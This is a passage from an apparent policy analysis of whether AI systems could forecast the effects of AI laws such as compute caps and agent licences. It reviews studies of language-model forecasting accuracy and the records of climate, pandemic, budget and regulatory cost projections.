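*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports the most careful test so far. Before running a trial, economists often publish a plan that specifies the programme, the participants and the outcomes they will measure. Vivalt gave six language models these plans and asked them to forecast the effects, such as how a set of pricing offers would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something. The models had no web access or other tools. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, has a knowledge cut-off of 30 April 2026, so Vivalt tested it only on papers that first appeared in May or later.

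Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much an outcome normally varies. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens to half of people, 0.1 SD is 5 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts on 862 questions from 21 papers were compared with two simpler forecasts, the average effect in the other papers and no effect.

| Forecast | Median error (SD) | Average error (SD) | Mean squared error |
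|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Always zero | | | 0.040 |

Part of each error comes from the trial, because a limited number of participants gives an imprecise measure of the true effect. For questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145, compared with 0.0323 for forecasts using the other papers' average.

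As a rougher comparison, Vivalt took an older collection of development studies and predicted each result from other studies of the same programme and outcome, such as the effect of cash grants on school enrolment. The median error was 0.093 SD. This suggests that a model reading a detailed plan can compete with a review of past trials, but it doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra beats one, because the two sets of studies differ.

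The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1, the oldest, did so 65.3% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. Legislators could use ranges like these because they describe the likely result itself, unlike the interval for a Scientist AI's posterior.

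The ranges can also change which option looks best. If a decision maker picked the top tenth of effects by the upper end of each range instead of the average forecast, between 21% and 40% of the picks would change. Some of that difference comes from noisy trials, but a legislator who cares most about extreme outcomes needs more than an average forecast for each option.

Leaks seem unlikely to explain the results. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had become public before a model's test period, and asked the models to report any results they remembered. The models reported none from the 39 papers that passed the first screening, but did report some from the excluded papers, so asking seems to catch at least some leaks. Vivalt also removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones each model had forecast most accurately, because leaks were most likely there. The models still beat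 the average of the remaining papers.

The selection of questions is a bigger concern. The plans yielded 14,103 possible questions, but only 1,459, from 36 papers, matched a published result closely enough to use. These questions come from unusually well-documented studies, and forecasts tended to be more accurate for longer plans. A forecast for an agent licence would probably be more accurate if the predictor had the enforcement rules and inspection budget as well as the text of the bill.

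Few of the questions concerned laws. Of the 39 papers, 37 reported randomized trials. The other two examined bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with SNAP benefits, US food assistance for people with low incomes. Both papers came from a registry that supplied only 53 of the 1,459 questions, so the overall accuracy would hardly change even if the models were very poor at forecasting the effects of laws.

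Newer models were modestly more accurate. On the same 862 questions, the mean squared error was 0.030 for GPT-5.1, 0.023 for GPT-5.5 and 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. Vivalt did not have people forecast the same results, so the experiment can't show whether the models beat human experts.

### Survey experiments and the size of effects

In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) compare a model with people. They collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a survey experiment, researchers show different groups different messages and compare their answers. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample would answer after seeing each message, and the difference between the simulated groups' answers was its forecast.

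GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results are unlikely to explain it. On a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

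The model systematically overestimated how large the effects were. A high correlation doesn't rule this out. If three messages change support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with the results but are twice as large. A legislator could use such forecasts to identify which of three versions of a licence would reduce accidents most, but they would exaggerate the benefit she has to weigh against the licence's cost.

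Earlier work had found similar accuracy on a smaller scale. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's predictions with those of 119 experts for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

Effects that depend on circumstances are harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* cites an attempt to reproduce 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Much of the dispute over a compute cap is about interactions. A cap may work well if China has a matching one and badly otherwise, and a forecaster that predicted only the average effect correctly would miss that difference.

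### Well-known policies

Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, asked language models about 40 policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had already measured. He chose studies prominent enough that the models' training data probably included them, so the experiment tests whether models can use information from their training, which should be easier than forecasting. Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompt styles, giving 8,000 answers, of which 79.6% were correct.

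That average combines two kinds of question. For 14 policies, the models had to answer yes or no, and they were right 98.7% of the time. But the correct answer was "no" for at least 13 of the 14, so answering no every time would have scored at least 93%. For the other 26 policies, the models had to identify whether an outcome had risen, fallen or stayed about the same. They were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 96.3% overall and 94.3% on the questions about direction, while GPT-4.1 scored 51.7% on the direction questions.

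Prompt wording made an even larger difference. On questions of direction, the models were right 72% of the time when asked plainly and 93% when told to reason step by step. Telling them to act as an experienced econometrician lowered the score to 53%. When the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy fell to 34%, no better than guessing.

Legislators often hear claims about what analysts agree on, so this weakness would matter in practice. The Scientist AI's contextualization step is meant to prevent it. Nobody has tested whether the step would work, but Yanjie He's prompts would be an easy way to test it.

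Some of the models' worst failures were on policies with surprising effects. When daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price for lateness instead of feeling obliged to be on time. The models predicted this correctly only 39% of the time, although the study is famous. They were right 38% of the time about laws that let people carry concealed handguns. The benchmark counts these laws as having increased violent crime, a finding that some researchers still dispute.

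Averaged over all prompts, the models predicted the direction of an effect about as accurately when the answer was surprising (69%) as when it was obvious (68%). But step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 27 points on obvious cases and only 14 on surprising ones. The smaller gain is a bad sign for forecasts about a compute cap, because the evasion model from the earlier example predicts a surprising effect, that a safety law would increase the risk.

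Asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer didn't help much either. It raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because a model that was wrong about a policy tended to be wrong in the same way each time. A legislature that got the same answer from a predictor ten times would therefore learn little about whether the answer was right.

### Rule changes on a platform

Some tests come closer to legislation because they involve a rule that applies to everyone at once. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, studied five rule changes made between November 2023 and October 2025 on the Chinese social network Weibo. The changes affected a feature that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. Under one change, Weibo began paying contributors 5 to 50 yuan for eligible corrections.

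The test had 40 questions. For each rule change, forecasters predicted whether four measures of activity, such as the number of corrections and of active contributors, would rise, fall or stay stable over the first two weeks, and again over days 29 to 90. GPT-6 Astra was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the average of 12 human forecasters. The other three models scored between 39% and 53%. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was slightly lower for the later period (63%) than for the first two weeks (70%).

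Each change applied to every Weibo user, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Fan and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to activity before the change, projected it forward, and counted activity as stable if it stayed within 20% of the projection. If something else happened in the same week, such as a major news story, its effect would be included in the outcomes used to score the forecasts. The researchers therefore say that their results concern activity associated with the policies and don't establish what the policies caused.

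The rule changes also came before GPT-6 Astra's cut-off, so the model could have read about them. Simple recall is less likely than with a famous study, though, because the researchers calculated the correct answers themselves from archived posts. Forty questions about five events on one platform are too few to show that the model is generally better than people.

Forecasting daily activity was much harder than forecasting the direction of the effect. In a second task, each language model helped set the parameters of a simulation of Weibo users. The researchers adjusted the simulation to match the first 10 or 30 days after the change, then used it to forecast daily activity for the following weeks. Across the models and measures, the average correlation between forecast and actual activity ranged from −0.10 to 0.16. One model had the smallest average error for displayed corrections even though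 its correlation was negative, because a smooth forecast through the middle of the data can have a small error while missing every peak.

Uncertainty about timing weakens the plan of writing a review date into a law and watching for early indicators. If a predictor forecasts that large training runs will leave the country but can't predict whether that will take three months or three years, a first year with no sign of departures isn't strong evidence that the runs will stay.

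Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) built *InterveneBench* from 744 published studies to test whether models can design a study that would measure a policy's effect, a skill related to forecasting that effect. They gave models each policy and its background, then compared the models' designs with those the researchers had used. Their main test used only the 74 studies published in 2025, to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training, though economists often circulate drafts long before publication.

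GPT-5.1, the best model working alone, scored 0.578 out of 1 overall and 49.3% on choosing the statistical method. Always choosing difference-in-differences, the method used in 42 of the 74 studies, would have scored about 57% under simple right-or-wrong marking. Dividing the work among several cooperating copies of the model raised the overall score to 0.665. The benchmark doesn't test estimates of effect size, so a model could do badly on it and still forecast well. But a legislature that wants to learn from its own law needs someone to plan the measurements before the law takes effect, and these models would have needed close supervision to do that. GPT-5.1 was also the least accurate of the six models in Vivalt's experiment, and newer models may do better.

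### Artificial worlds

Even a perfect trial can't show the same participant both with and without the programme. In an artificial world, a tester can run the same starting situation with and without a policy, and see the outcome of every option, including those a real legislature would have rejected. The tester also knows how that world works, so they can check whether a forecaster was right for the right reasons. Ren and colleagues relied mainly on partly artificial data for the same purpose, because real social media records show who reposted a message but not what caused them to.

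*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial worlds to separate good predictions from correct explanations. Each world is a laboratory with crystals whose properties, such as temperature and conductivity, affect one another and a frequency. The causal links are random in each world, so a model can't have read about them. The model sees a few earlier measurements and may run a limited number of experiments on one crystal. It then has to predict the frequency of another crystal governed by the same equations and state which properties it thinks cause which.

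The researchers scored the model's stated links from 0 to 1 using F₁, a measure that is high only if most of the stated links are real and most of the real links are stated. GPT-5.2 got the following results in worlds with six variables.

| Evidence available to GPT-5.2 | Correct predictions | Causal links (F₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier measurements only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Earlier measurements and its own experiments | 80% | 0.80 |

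With measurements alone, the model predicted better but was much worse at working out how the world operated. This was possible because the second crystal followed the same equations as the earlier ones, so a model could predict its frequency using a formula that fitted past frequencies, even if the rest of its causal picture was wrong.

A predictor with wrong causal assumptions can forecast well until a new law changes one of the relations that produced the past data. Suppose that in every region, the number of large data centres is twice the level of AI activity, and the number of security incidents equals that level. A predictor that models data centres as the cause of incidents will correctly forecast one incident for every two data centres. Now suppose a law halves the number of large data centres in a region that had 20, and developers move the same work into smaller buildings. The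 predictor forecasts 5 incidents, but there are still 10. Tests on regions without the law would not have revealed this error.

A forecaster predicting the effects of a law without precedent is in the same position as the model that had only earlier measurements. It may have a great deal of data from before the law but none from experiments with the law itself. Its record on ordinary forecasting questions would then be a poor guide to its causal understanding, just as the 92% was a poor guide to GPT-5.2's.

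When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of experimental results in worlds with four variables, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its account of the causal links got worse. It apparently used the results as extra data to fit the formula. A predictor trained on thousands of published policy trials might likewise get better at forecasting similar trials without learning why the policies worked.

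Many of GPT-5-mini's failures came from stopping too soon. Successful and unsuccessful runs both left about half of the permitted experiments unused, but the unsuccessful ones usually ended with an explanation that contradicted data the model had already collected. A single instruction to check the explanation against the data raised accuracy from 48% to 60%. The Scientist AI's training ought to prevent such contradictions, and CausaLab would be a reasonable place to test whether it does.

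Other evidence suggests that an explicit causal model helps a language model predict the size of effects. *Automated social science* describes experiments in which language models acted out social situations, including an auction. Asked directly, a model could predict whether each cause would raise or lower the outcome, but not reliably by how much. Its predictions improved dramatically when the researchers gave it the causal model they had fitted to the simulated data. This supports the Scientist AI's reliance on causal models, but the researchers had to run the simulation first to get theirs, and no such data would exist for a compute cap.

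CausaLab's worlds are also very simple, with between three and seven variables, and even GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 64% with seven. The experiments shift a property's baseline and leave its other causes in place, whereas do(cap) would override whatever normally decides whether a cap exists. The crystals in these worlds also can't react to a forecast or look for loopholes, as regulated companies might.

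### From local programmes to a compute cap

As a first estimate, we can assume, optimistically, that a forecast about a compute cap would be as accurate as the forecasts in Vivalt's results. In the earlier example, the risk of disaster is 7.4% without a cap and 3.7% with one. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.26 for a risk of 7.4%, so the cap's effect is about 0.14 SD. GPT-6 Astra's median error of 0.053 SD would be 1.4 percentage points, and its average error would be 2.6 points. A forecaster with errors of that size would usually be right that the cap helps but could be badly wrong about how much.

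If the disaster were rarer, with a risk of 0.5% that the cap halved, the effect would be 0.035 SD, which is smaller than the median error. The errors would probably shrink too, since a forecaster who knows that disasters are rare won't predict a large change. But a small error would then prove very little, because a forecaster who always predicted no effect would also have a small error.

A forecast about a cap is likely to be less accurate than one about a trial, because a trial averages over many people and individual surprises largely cancel out. If 1,000 people each have a 30% chance of responding to a programme, the share who respond will almost always be between 27% and 33%. If five AI companies each independently have a 30% chance of moving their training runs abroad, there is a 17% chance that none will move and a 16% chance that at least three will. Even a predictor with the exact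 probability for each company couldn't forecast with confidence how many would move.

The effect of a policy can also change with its scale. A training course for 500 people doesn't change the local job market, but giving the same course to everyone would change wages and the value of the qualification. A compute cap in one US state might do little except move data centres to another state. A national cap would be harder to avoid, but it would also affect chip prices and foreign governments' plans. Testing forecasts of the state cap's effects, even with a perfect natural experiment, wouldn't show whether forecasts of the national cap's effects were accurate.

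Accuracy may not carry over from one question to another, even when both are about the same people. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) measured a language model's general knowledge by how many real observations a standard statistical method needs to predict as well as the model. For US households, the statistical method needed about 600 observations to match the model on home ownership but only about 20 on hourly wages. Nobody has a comparable figure for the behaviour of AI developers under a cap. The paper's approach extends to the effects of policies, but it needs data on cases with and without the policy, and a new kind of law has no such data.

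Some links in the causal chain behind a forecast do resemble the questions in these experiments. For example, a regulator could run small trials to find out whether a reminder letter gets more developers to register their models, or whether random inspections make reports of computing use more accurate. Both questions involve many similar decisions, with results within months. If the regulator published its plans beforehand, as economists do, and recorded AI forecasts before the results came in, legislators would have measured error rates for those links. An agent licence could involve thousands of applications, so it would allow many such tests. A cap that binds only a few companies would allow fewer, and a worldwide pause almost none.

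These experiments would not test forecasts of how compliance affects the chance of a disaster. A predictor could accurately forecast how many developers register but not whether registration makes a catastrophe less likely.

It is unclear whether a Scientist AI would do better or worse than the language models in these experiments. It would learn from much of the same text, so it should have access to the same knowledge about how people respond to policies, and it is designed to avoid some of the failures seen here, such as treating an invented consensus as real. Researchers could run all of these tests on a prototype without changing them. Contamination might also be easier to rule out, because an auditor could search the predictor's fixed dataset for a trial's result instead of relying on the developer's stated cut-off date.

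## The record of official projections that depend on a policy

Governments have relied for decades on forecasts about laws that apply to a whole country, which randomized trials rarely cover. Budget officials estimate what a health bill will cost, regulators estimate what a pollution rule will cost factories, and scientists project temperatures or infections under different policies. Researchers have since checked some of these forecasts. The forecasts were made by people using conventional computer models, so their accuracy is little evidence of how accurate a Scientist AI would be, but the reviews show how to check such forecasts and where they tend to go wrong.

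### Wrong premises and wrong models

A forecast that depends on a policy can fail because the forecaster's assumptions didn't hold, or because the model was wrong about what would follow from them.

Take an invented agent licence. A forecaster assumes that 80% of developers will comply. The model predicts 100 serious incidents a year without a licence, and half an incident fewer for each percentage point of compliance, so the forecast is 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 60 incidents. A year later, only 50% of developers have complied and there have been 85 incidents, 25 more than forecast. To split this error, a reviewer puts the real compliance rate into the same model:

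100 − 0.5 × 50 = 75

The wrong premise explains the 15 incidents between 60 and 75, and the wrong model explains the 10 between 75 and 85.

If 60 incidents had occurred, the forecast would have looked perfect. But the model would still have predicted 75 incidents at the real compliance rate. Two errors of 15 would have cancelled out, so the forecast's apparent success would be no reason to trust the model about the next licence.

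Even after the split, the legislator doesn't know how many incidents the licence prevented. It may have prevented 15, if each percentage point of compliance prevents only 0.3 incidents, or 25, as the model predicts for 50% compliance, if there would have been 110 incidents without it. Both possibilities fit the 85 incidents, because nobody observed the same year without a licence.

The split also depends on what the legislator asked. If she asked what would happen with 80% compliance, the low compliance isn't a forecasting error. If she asked what would happen if Congress passed the licence, the model had to predict compliance too, so all 25 incidents count as forecasting error.

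### Climate projections

Climate scientists have made forecasts that separate projecting emissions from calculating their effect on temperature. A climate model starts from an assumed path for forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, and calculates the resulting temperatures. The emissions behind that path come from social and economic projections outside the model (McKitrick 2020).

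Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), checked 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, against temperatures up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, meaning that the difference was within the 95% margin of uncertainty. To remove errors in the assumed emissions, the researchers then compared warming per unit of forcing:

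implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is a set of projections that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988 and that featured in testimony to Congress. Scenario B, which they considered the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54%. Roughly half of that error came from the scenario's assumed forcing, which grew 27% faster than the real forcing did. The model produced about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the margin of uncertainty.

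Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and a score below 0 means the projection was less accurate than predicting no change.

| Projection | Score for warming over time | Score for warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, Scenario A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, Scenario B (middle) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
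| Hansen, Scenario C (drastic cuts) | 0.66 | 0.28 |

In Mitchell's projection, two errors cancelled out. Like other models of its time, it ignored the time oceans take to absorb heat, which made it too sensitive, but it also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low. The average score across all 17 projections was 0.69 on both measures, so correcting the premise revealed about as much error as it removed.

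Scenario C is the closest of these to a forecast for a drastic law, and the world didn't follow it. All three Hansen scenarios came from the same model, so they should score about equally well once their assumed forcing is corrected, but Scenario C scores much worse. Hausfather and colleagues attribute this to the correction method, which assumes that warming is proportional to forcing and becomes unreliable when the assumed forcing is very different from the real one. Even in climate science, which has good data and stable physical laws, the hardest forecasts to check are those for scenarios that didn't happen.

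The good results for climate models also exclude errors in predicting human behaviour, such as how much coal people will burn. That exclusion is fair when judging a physical model, but not when judging a forecast of a compute cap's effects, because the legislator mostly wants to know how companies will respond.

### Epidemic scenarios

Epidemics are a closer comparison because they depend on both biology and behaviour. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub released 14 rounds of projections of cases, hospitalizations and deaths. In each round, between four and nine teams modelled the same four scenarios. Most of the scenarios combined a high or low value for one assumption, such as vaccine uptake, with a high or low value for another, such as how easily a new variant spread.

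In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first checked the scenarios' assumptions. They had enough data to check 19 of them, and in 14 cases the true value lay between the high and low values assumed. The more serious problem was that the scenarios left out variants nobody had anticipated, which overturned the assumptions in 7 of the 14 rounds, after 22 weeks on average. The Omicron variant made another round obsolete before the hub could release it.

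To judge the models separately from the scenarios, the researchers dropped the weeks after an unexpected variant had taken over and kept only the one or two scenarios closest to events, which left 31% of the original material. Even then, the models were overconfident. A typical model's 95% ranges for cases contained the real number only 40% of the time. The hub's combined forecast had ranges that contained it 79% of the time, and its error score was about half that of a forecast that cases would stay level. The combined forecast correctly identified whether numbers were rising, steady or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, but it identified only 24% of the increases, when officials most need a warning.

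If the models had been sound, the scenarios whose assumptions were closest to what happened should have given the best forecasts. They did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons, and Howerton and colleagues conclude that the combined forecast was sometimes accurate for the wrong reasons.

The review did not assess the differences between scenarios with and without an intervention, which a legislator would most want to know and which the researchers note an official needs when deciding whether to intervene. Several early rounds included scenarios with stronger or weaker public health restrictions, but the researchers found no compliance data detailed enough to check them. The projections had nonetheless directly informed the decision to recommend booster vaccines for a wide range of ages in 2022.

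### Budget estimates

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of either house approves. According to CBO, each estimate gives a specific amount for the bill's effect compared with current law, usually over ten years. In the terms used here, that is the difference between two intervention forecasts, one for the bill and one for no new law.

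CBO's regular projections, called the baseline, assume that current laws will generally stay the same (CBO 2023), and CBO can check them fairly well. Congress always passes some new laws, so CBO (2026) removes their estimated effects before measuring the error. After such adjustments, CBO found that its May 2022 projections for 2023 were 9% too low for spending and 11% too high for revenue, an unusually large miss. This method relies on CBO's own estimates of what the new laws did.

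Those estimates are much harder to check. Elmendorf (2013), then CBO's director, explains in *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections* that most of the bills never become law, so nobody can determine whether their estimates were accurate. Even when a bill passes, its effect may be a small part of a large account, and there may be no way to know what the government would have spent without it. The estimates that can be checked are mostly for laws whose money the Treasury can track separately.

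| Law | CBO's original estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare drug benefit (2003), cost through 2013 | $552 billion | $358 billion |
| Recovery Act (2009), spending through 2012 | $519 billion | $555 billion |
| Emergency unemployment benefits (12 laws), through 2012 | $199 billion | $208 billion |
| Radio spectrum auctions (1997 law) | About $25 billion | About a third less |
| Radio spectrum auctions (2005 law) | About $25 billion | About 30% more |

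The estimates were closest when the government mostly paid out set amounts through existing channels. CBO did worse when the result depended on a market. It expected drug spending to keep growing quickly, but patents on many expensive drugs expired and few new drugs appeared. The outcome figure for the drug benefit includes a projection for its final year.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 was a harder test because it changed the choices of individuals, employers and states. CBO and Congress's tax staff forecast the cost of the law's main health insurance subsidies in 2010 and in 2013, after the Supreme Court had made part of the law optional for states. For 2014 and 2015 combined, the 2010 forecast was 14% too high and the 2013 forecast was 14% too low. For 2016, they were 43% and 29% too high. The 2013 forecast reflected the law more accurately and used newer data, yet most of the error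 for 2016 remained. CBO attributes the errors mainly to the economy and to how people and employers responded to the law.

The same 2010 forecast was nearly right about insurance coverage. It predicted that 92% of people under 65 would be insured in 2016, and the rate measured by a survey was 90%, up from 83% in 2013. A legislator who had checked only coverage would have trusted the cost estimate too much. Consulting more experts wouldn't have helped much, because the average of three other organizations' estimates for 2016 was about as far off as CBO's.

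### Costs of regulation

AI laws would mostly impose costs on companies instead of spending public money, so forecasts for other regulations are a closer match than forecasts of public spending. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' forecasts with later studies of 28 rules, mainly US rules on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

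Whether legislators should discount such forecasts depends partly on why the forecasts were wrong. The 1999 version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, counted a forecast as accurate if the result was within 25% of it or within its stated margin of error. For 25 rules, the study separated the cost per unit of pollution removed from the amount removed.

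| Forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution removed | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit removed | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Some rules cost less than forecast because they achieved less than planned. After the US workplace safety agency set a standard for coke ovens in 1976, the industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many plants didn't fully comply. Likewise, if a compute cap costs developers surprisingly little, they may be evading it. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, examined 34 comparisons of estimates with outcomes and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

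In other cases, companies found cheaper ways to comply. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power plants, analysts assumed that older boilers could burn a mixture with no more than 5% low-sulphur coal. Plant operators found that some could burn 40%. Meanwhile, railway deregulation and other changes unrelated to the rule cut emissions by about two million tons, a reduction the forecast had attributed to the rule.

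Companies often respond to rules in ways regulators don't expect. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed 28 studies of 13 rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found that companies complied differently than predicted for 10 of the rules. The EPA expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to meet a new standard within ten years, but the railways rebuilt only 6%. Some paper mills moved away from bleached paper instead of installing equipment to clean up after the bleaching.

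These rules aren't a random sample. Fourteen of the 28 studies concern power plants, which must report detailed data to federal agencies. Rules for industries that report less are less likely to be reviewed, so nobody knows whether forecasts for them were better or worse.

### The Lucas critique

Many of these surprises are examples of a problem that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. People act partly in response to the rules, so a pattern in their past behaviour may disappear when the rules change. In his best-known example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government accepts more inflation to reduce unemployment, the gain in employment fades once workers and companies expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices.

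Suppose developers release 40 large AI agents a year, and a new law requires a $5 million licence for any agent above a certain size. Developers can avoid the licence by making an agent slightly smaller. If that would cost them $2 million in lost sales for each of 25 agents and $20 million for each of the other 15, they will shrink the 25 and apply for only 15 licences. A forecaster who relies on the past pattern would predict 40 applications. If the licence cost $1 million, developers would apply for all 40.

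Lucas's remedy was to model how people choose, using their aims and constraints, which are more likely to stay the same when the rules change. A forecaster who does this can predict the number of applications at a price no government has charged. The forecast still fails if the model omits an option. If developers can also move an agent's development abroad for $4 million, they will do so for the remaining 15 agents, and no one will apply at $5 million.

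A Scientist AI's causal model can correctly predict the effect of do(licence) if its equation for developers' releases includes the cost of a licence as a cause. If the equation only states that developers release 40 large agents a year, the forecast is subject to the Lucas critique, because the licence changes how many they release. The design's assumption that future mechanisms repeat past ones could still hold for how developers decide what to release. But data from years without a licence fit both equations equally well, so the predictor would have to learn how developers respond to such costs from other cases, such as taxes or export controls.

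Modelling behaviour helps, but the official record suggests it only partly solves the problem. CBO's health insurance model already included research on how individuals and employers respond to prices, and its projections for 2016 were still far off. Howerton and colleagues list changes in behaviour during a lull in infections among the likely reasons the hub's projections missed the size and timing of the Delta wave. A predictor given thousands of accounts of how companies got around past rules might identify more ways to avoid a rule than a regulator's engineers do, including moving abroad. It would still have to estimate how much each would cost a particular developer, which the developer has reason to keep private, and what each developer expects about enforcement and repeal.

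### What made the forecasts checkable

Repetition helped in all four fields, though less than one would expect from the number of projections. The COVID-19 hub released nearly 1.8 million projections, but they all concerned one pandemic in one country, so a single unexpected variant could make thousands of them wrong at once. An agent licence would provide more cases than a national compute cap, which would provide only one even if a predictor made a separate forecast for every company and month.

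Reviewers also needed data on whether a projection's assumptions had held. They had records of greenhouse gases, vaccinations and federal spending, but lacked adequate data on compliance with public health restrictions, so they did not check the scenarios that depended on it. Computing power is measurable in principle, and a compute cap could require developers to report how much they use. These reports would be least reliable when developers were evading the cap, and a forecast is most likely to fail in those cases.

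Hausfather and colleagues could test projections from the 1970s because the original papers gave the assumed carbon dioxide levels as well as the projected temperatures. The COVID-19 hub published its scenarios and projections in a public repository. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (2025) describes shared software that epidemiologists have since built to collect and evaluate forecasts from many teams. A similar system could hold forecasts about AI laws. Howerton and colleagues suggest that a better test would rerun the old models with the assumptions that turned out to be true. This should be easy with a Scientist AI if its developers keep a copy of the predictor and its dataset. In the licence example, a reviewer could give the old copy the real compliance rate of 50% and see whether it predicted 85 incidents.

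Short horizons help because reviewers get results sooner and the premises have less time to fail. A new training method that needs much less computing power could invalidate a forecast about a compute cap, as unforeseen variants invalidated the hub's scenarios. Some effects of an agent licence would be measurable within months, but not its effect on the risk of catastrophe. None of the four records includes successful forecasts of an event that had never happened before.

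Legislators can provide some of the missing conditions. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023), in *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, recommend that regulators, when they adopt a rule, decide what to measure and how to collect and analyse the data. For an agent licence, legislators could archive the forecasts and their assumptions before the vote, and require developers to report incidents for some time before the licence takes effect. Without those reports, a reviewer would have little basis for estimating how many incidents would have occurred if the law had not passed.

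## Expert panels and models on compute caps, agent licences and pauses

An archived forecast helps a later reviewer only if it concerns a definite law, and "a compute cap" or "a pause" could describe many laws. A forecasting question has to specify the law's threshold, the companies and countries it binds, how it is enforced, its start and end dates, and the alternative it is compared with. Real bills and treaty drafts provide only some of these details. The question also needs an outcome and a deadline. Most of the examples below keep the ones used earlier, an AI system causing at least 10,000 deaths in a single event before 1 January 2032.

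### Compute caps

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty with numerical limits on AI training and unmonitored chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

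These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, four times as much as the draft would permit. Companies could keep running existing models but couldn't train new ones at that scale. The draft therefore combines a compute cap with a development pause. A forecaster asked about "a compute cap" might have something much milder in mind.

| Part of the question | What the draft provides | What the person asking must add |
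|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval above 10²² | Which computation counts |
| Who is bound | The US, China and other states that join | Which other states join |
| Enforcement | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions and, if those fail, disruption of projects | Whether to assume that it works |
| Start | In stages, beginning with transparency measures | A date for the full limits |
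| End | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | A date, or a condition that a judge could check |
| Alternative | Continued racing | The laws that would otherwise be in force |
| Outcome | No premature superintelligence | 10,000 deaths in one event, before 2032 |

A forecasting question about a compute cap depends on the threshold chosen. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists one threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and another, from the campaign group PauseAI, of 10²⁵. A new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would be illegal under the first but not the second. Experts also disagree about whether to count only the computation used for initial training or to include what developers later use to improve and run the model.

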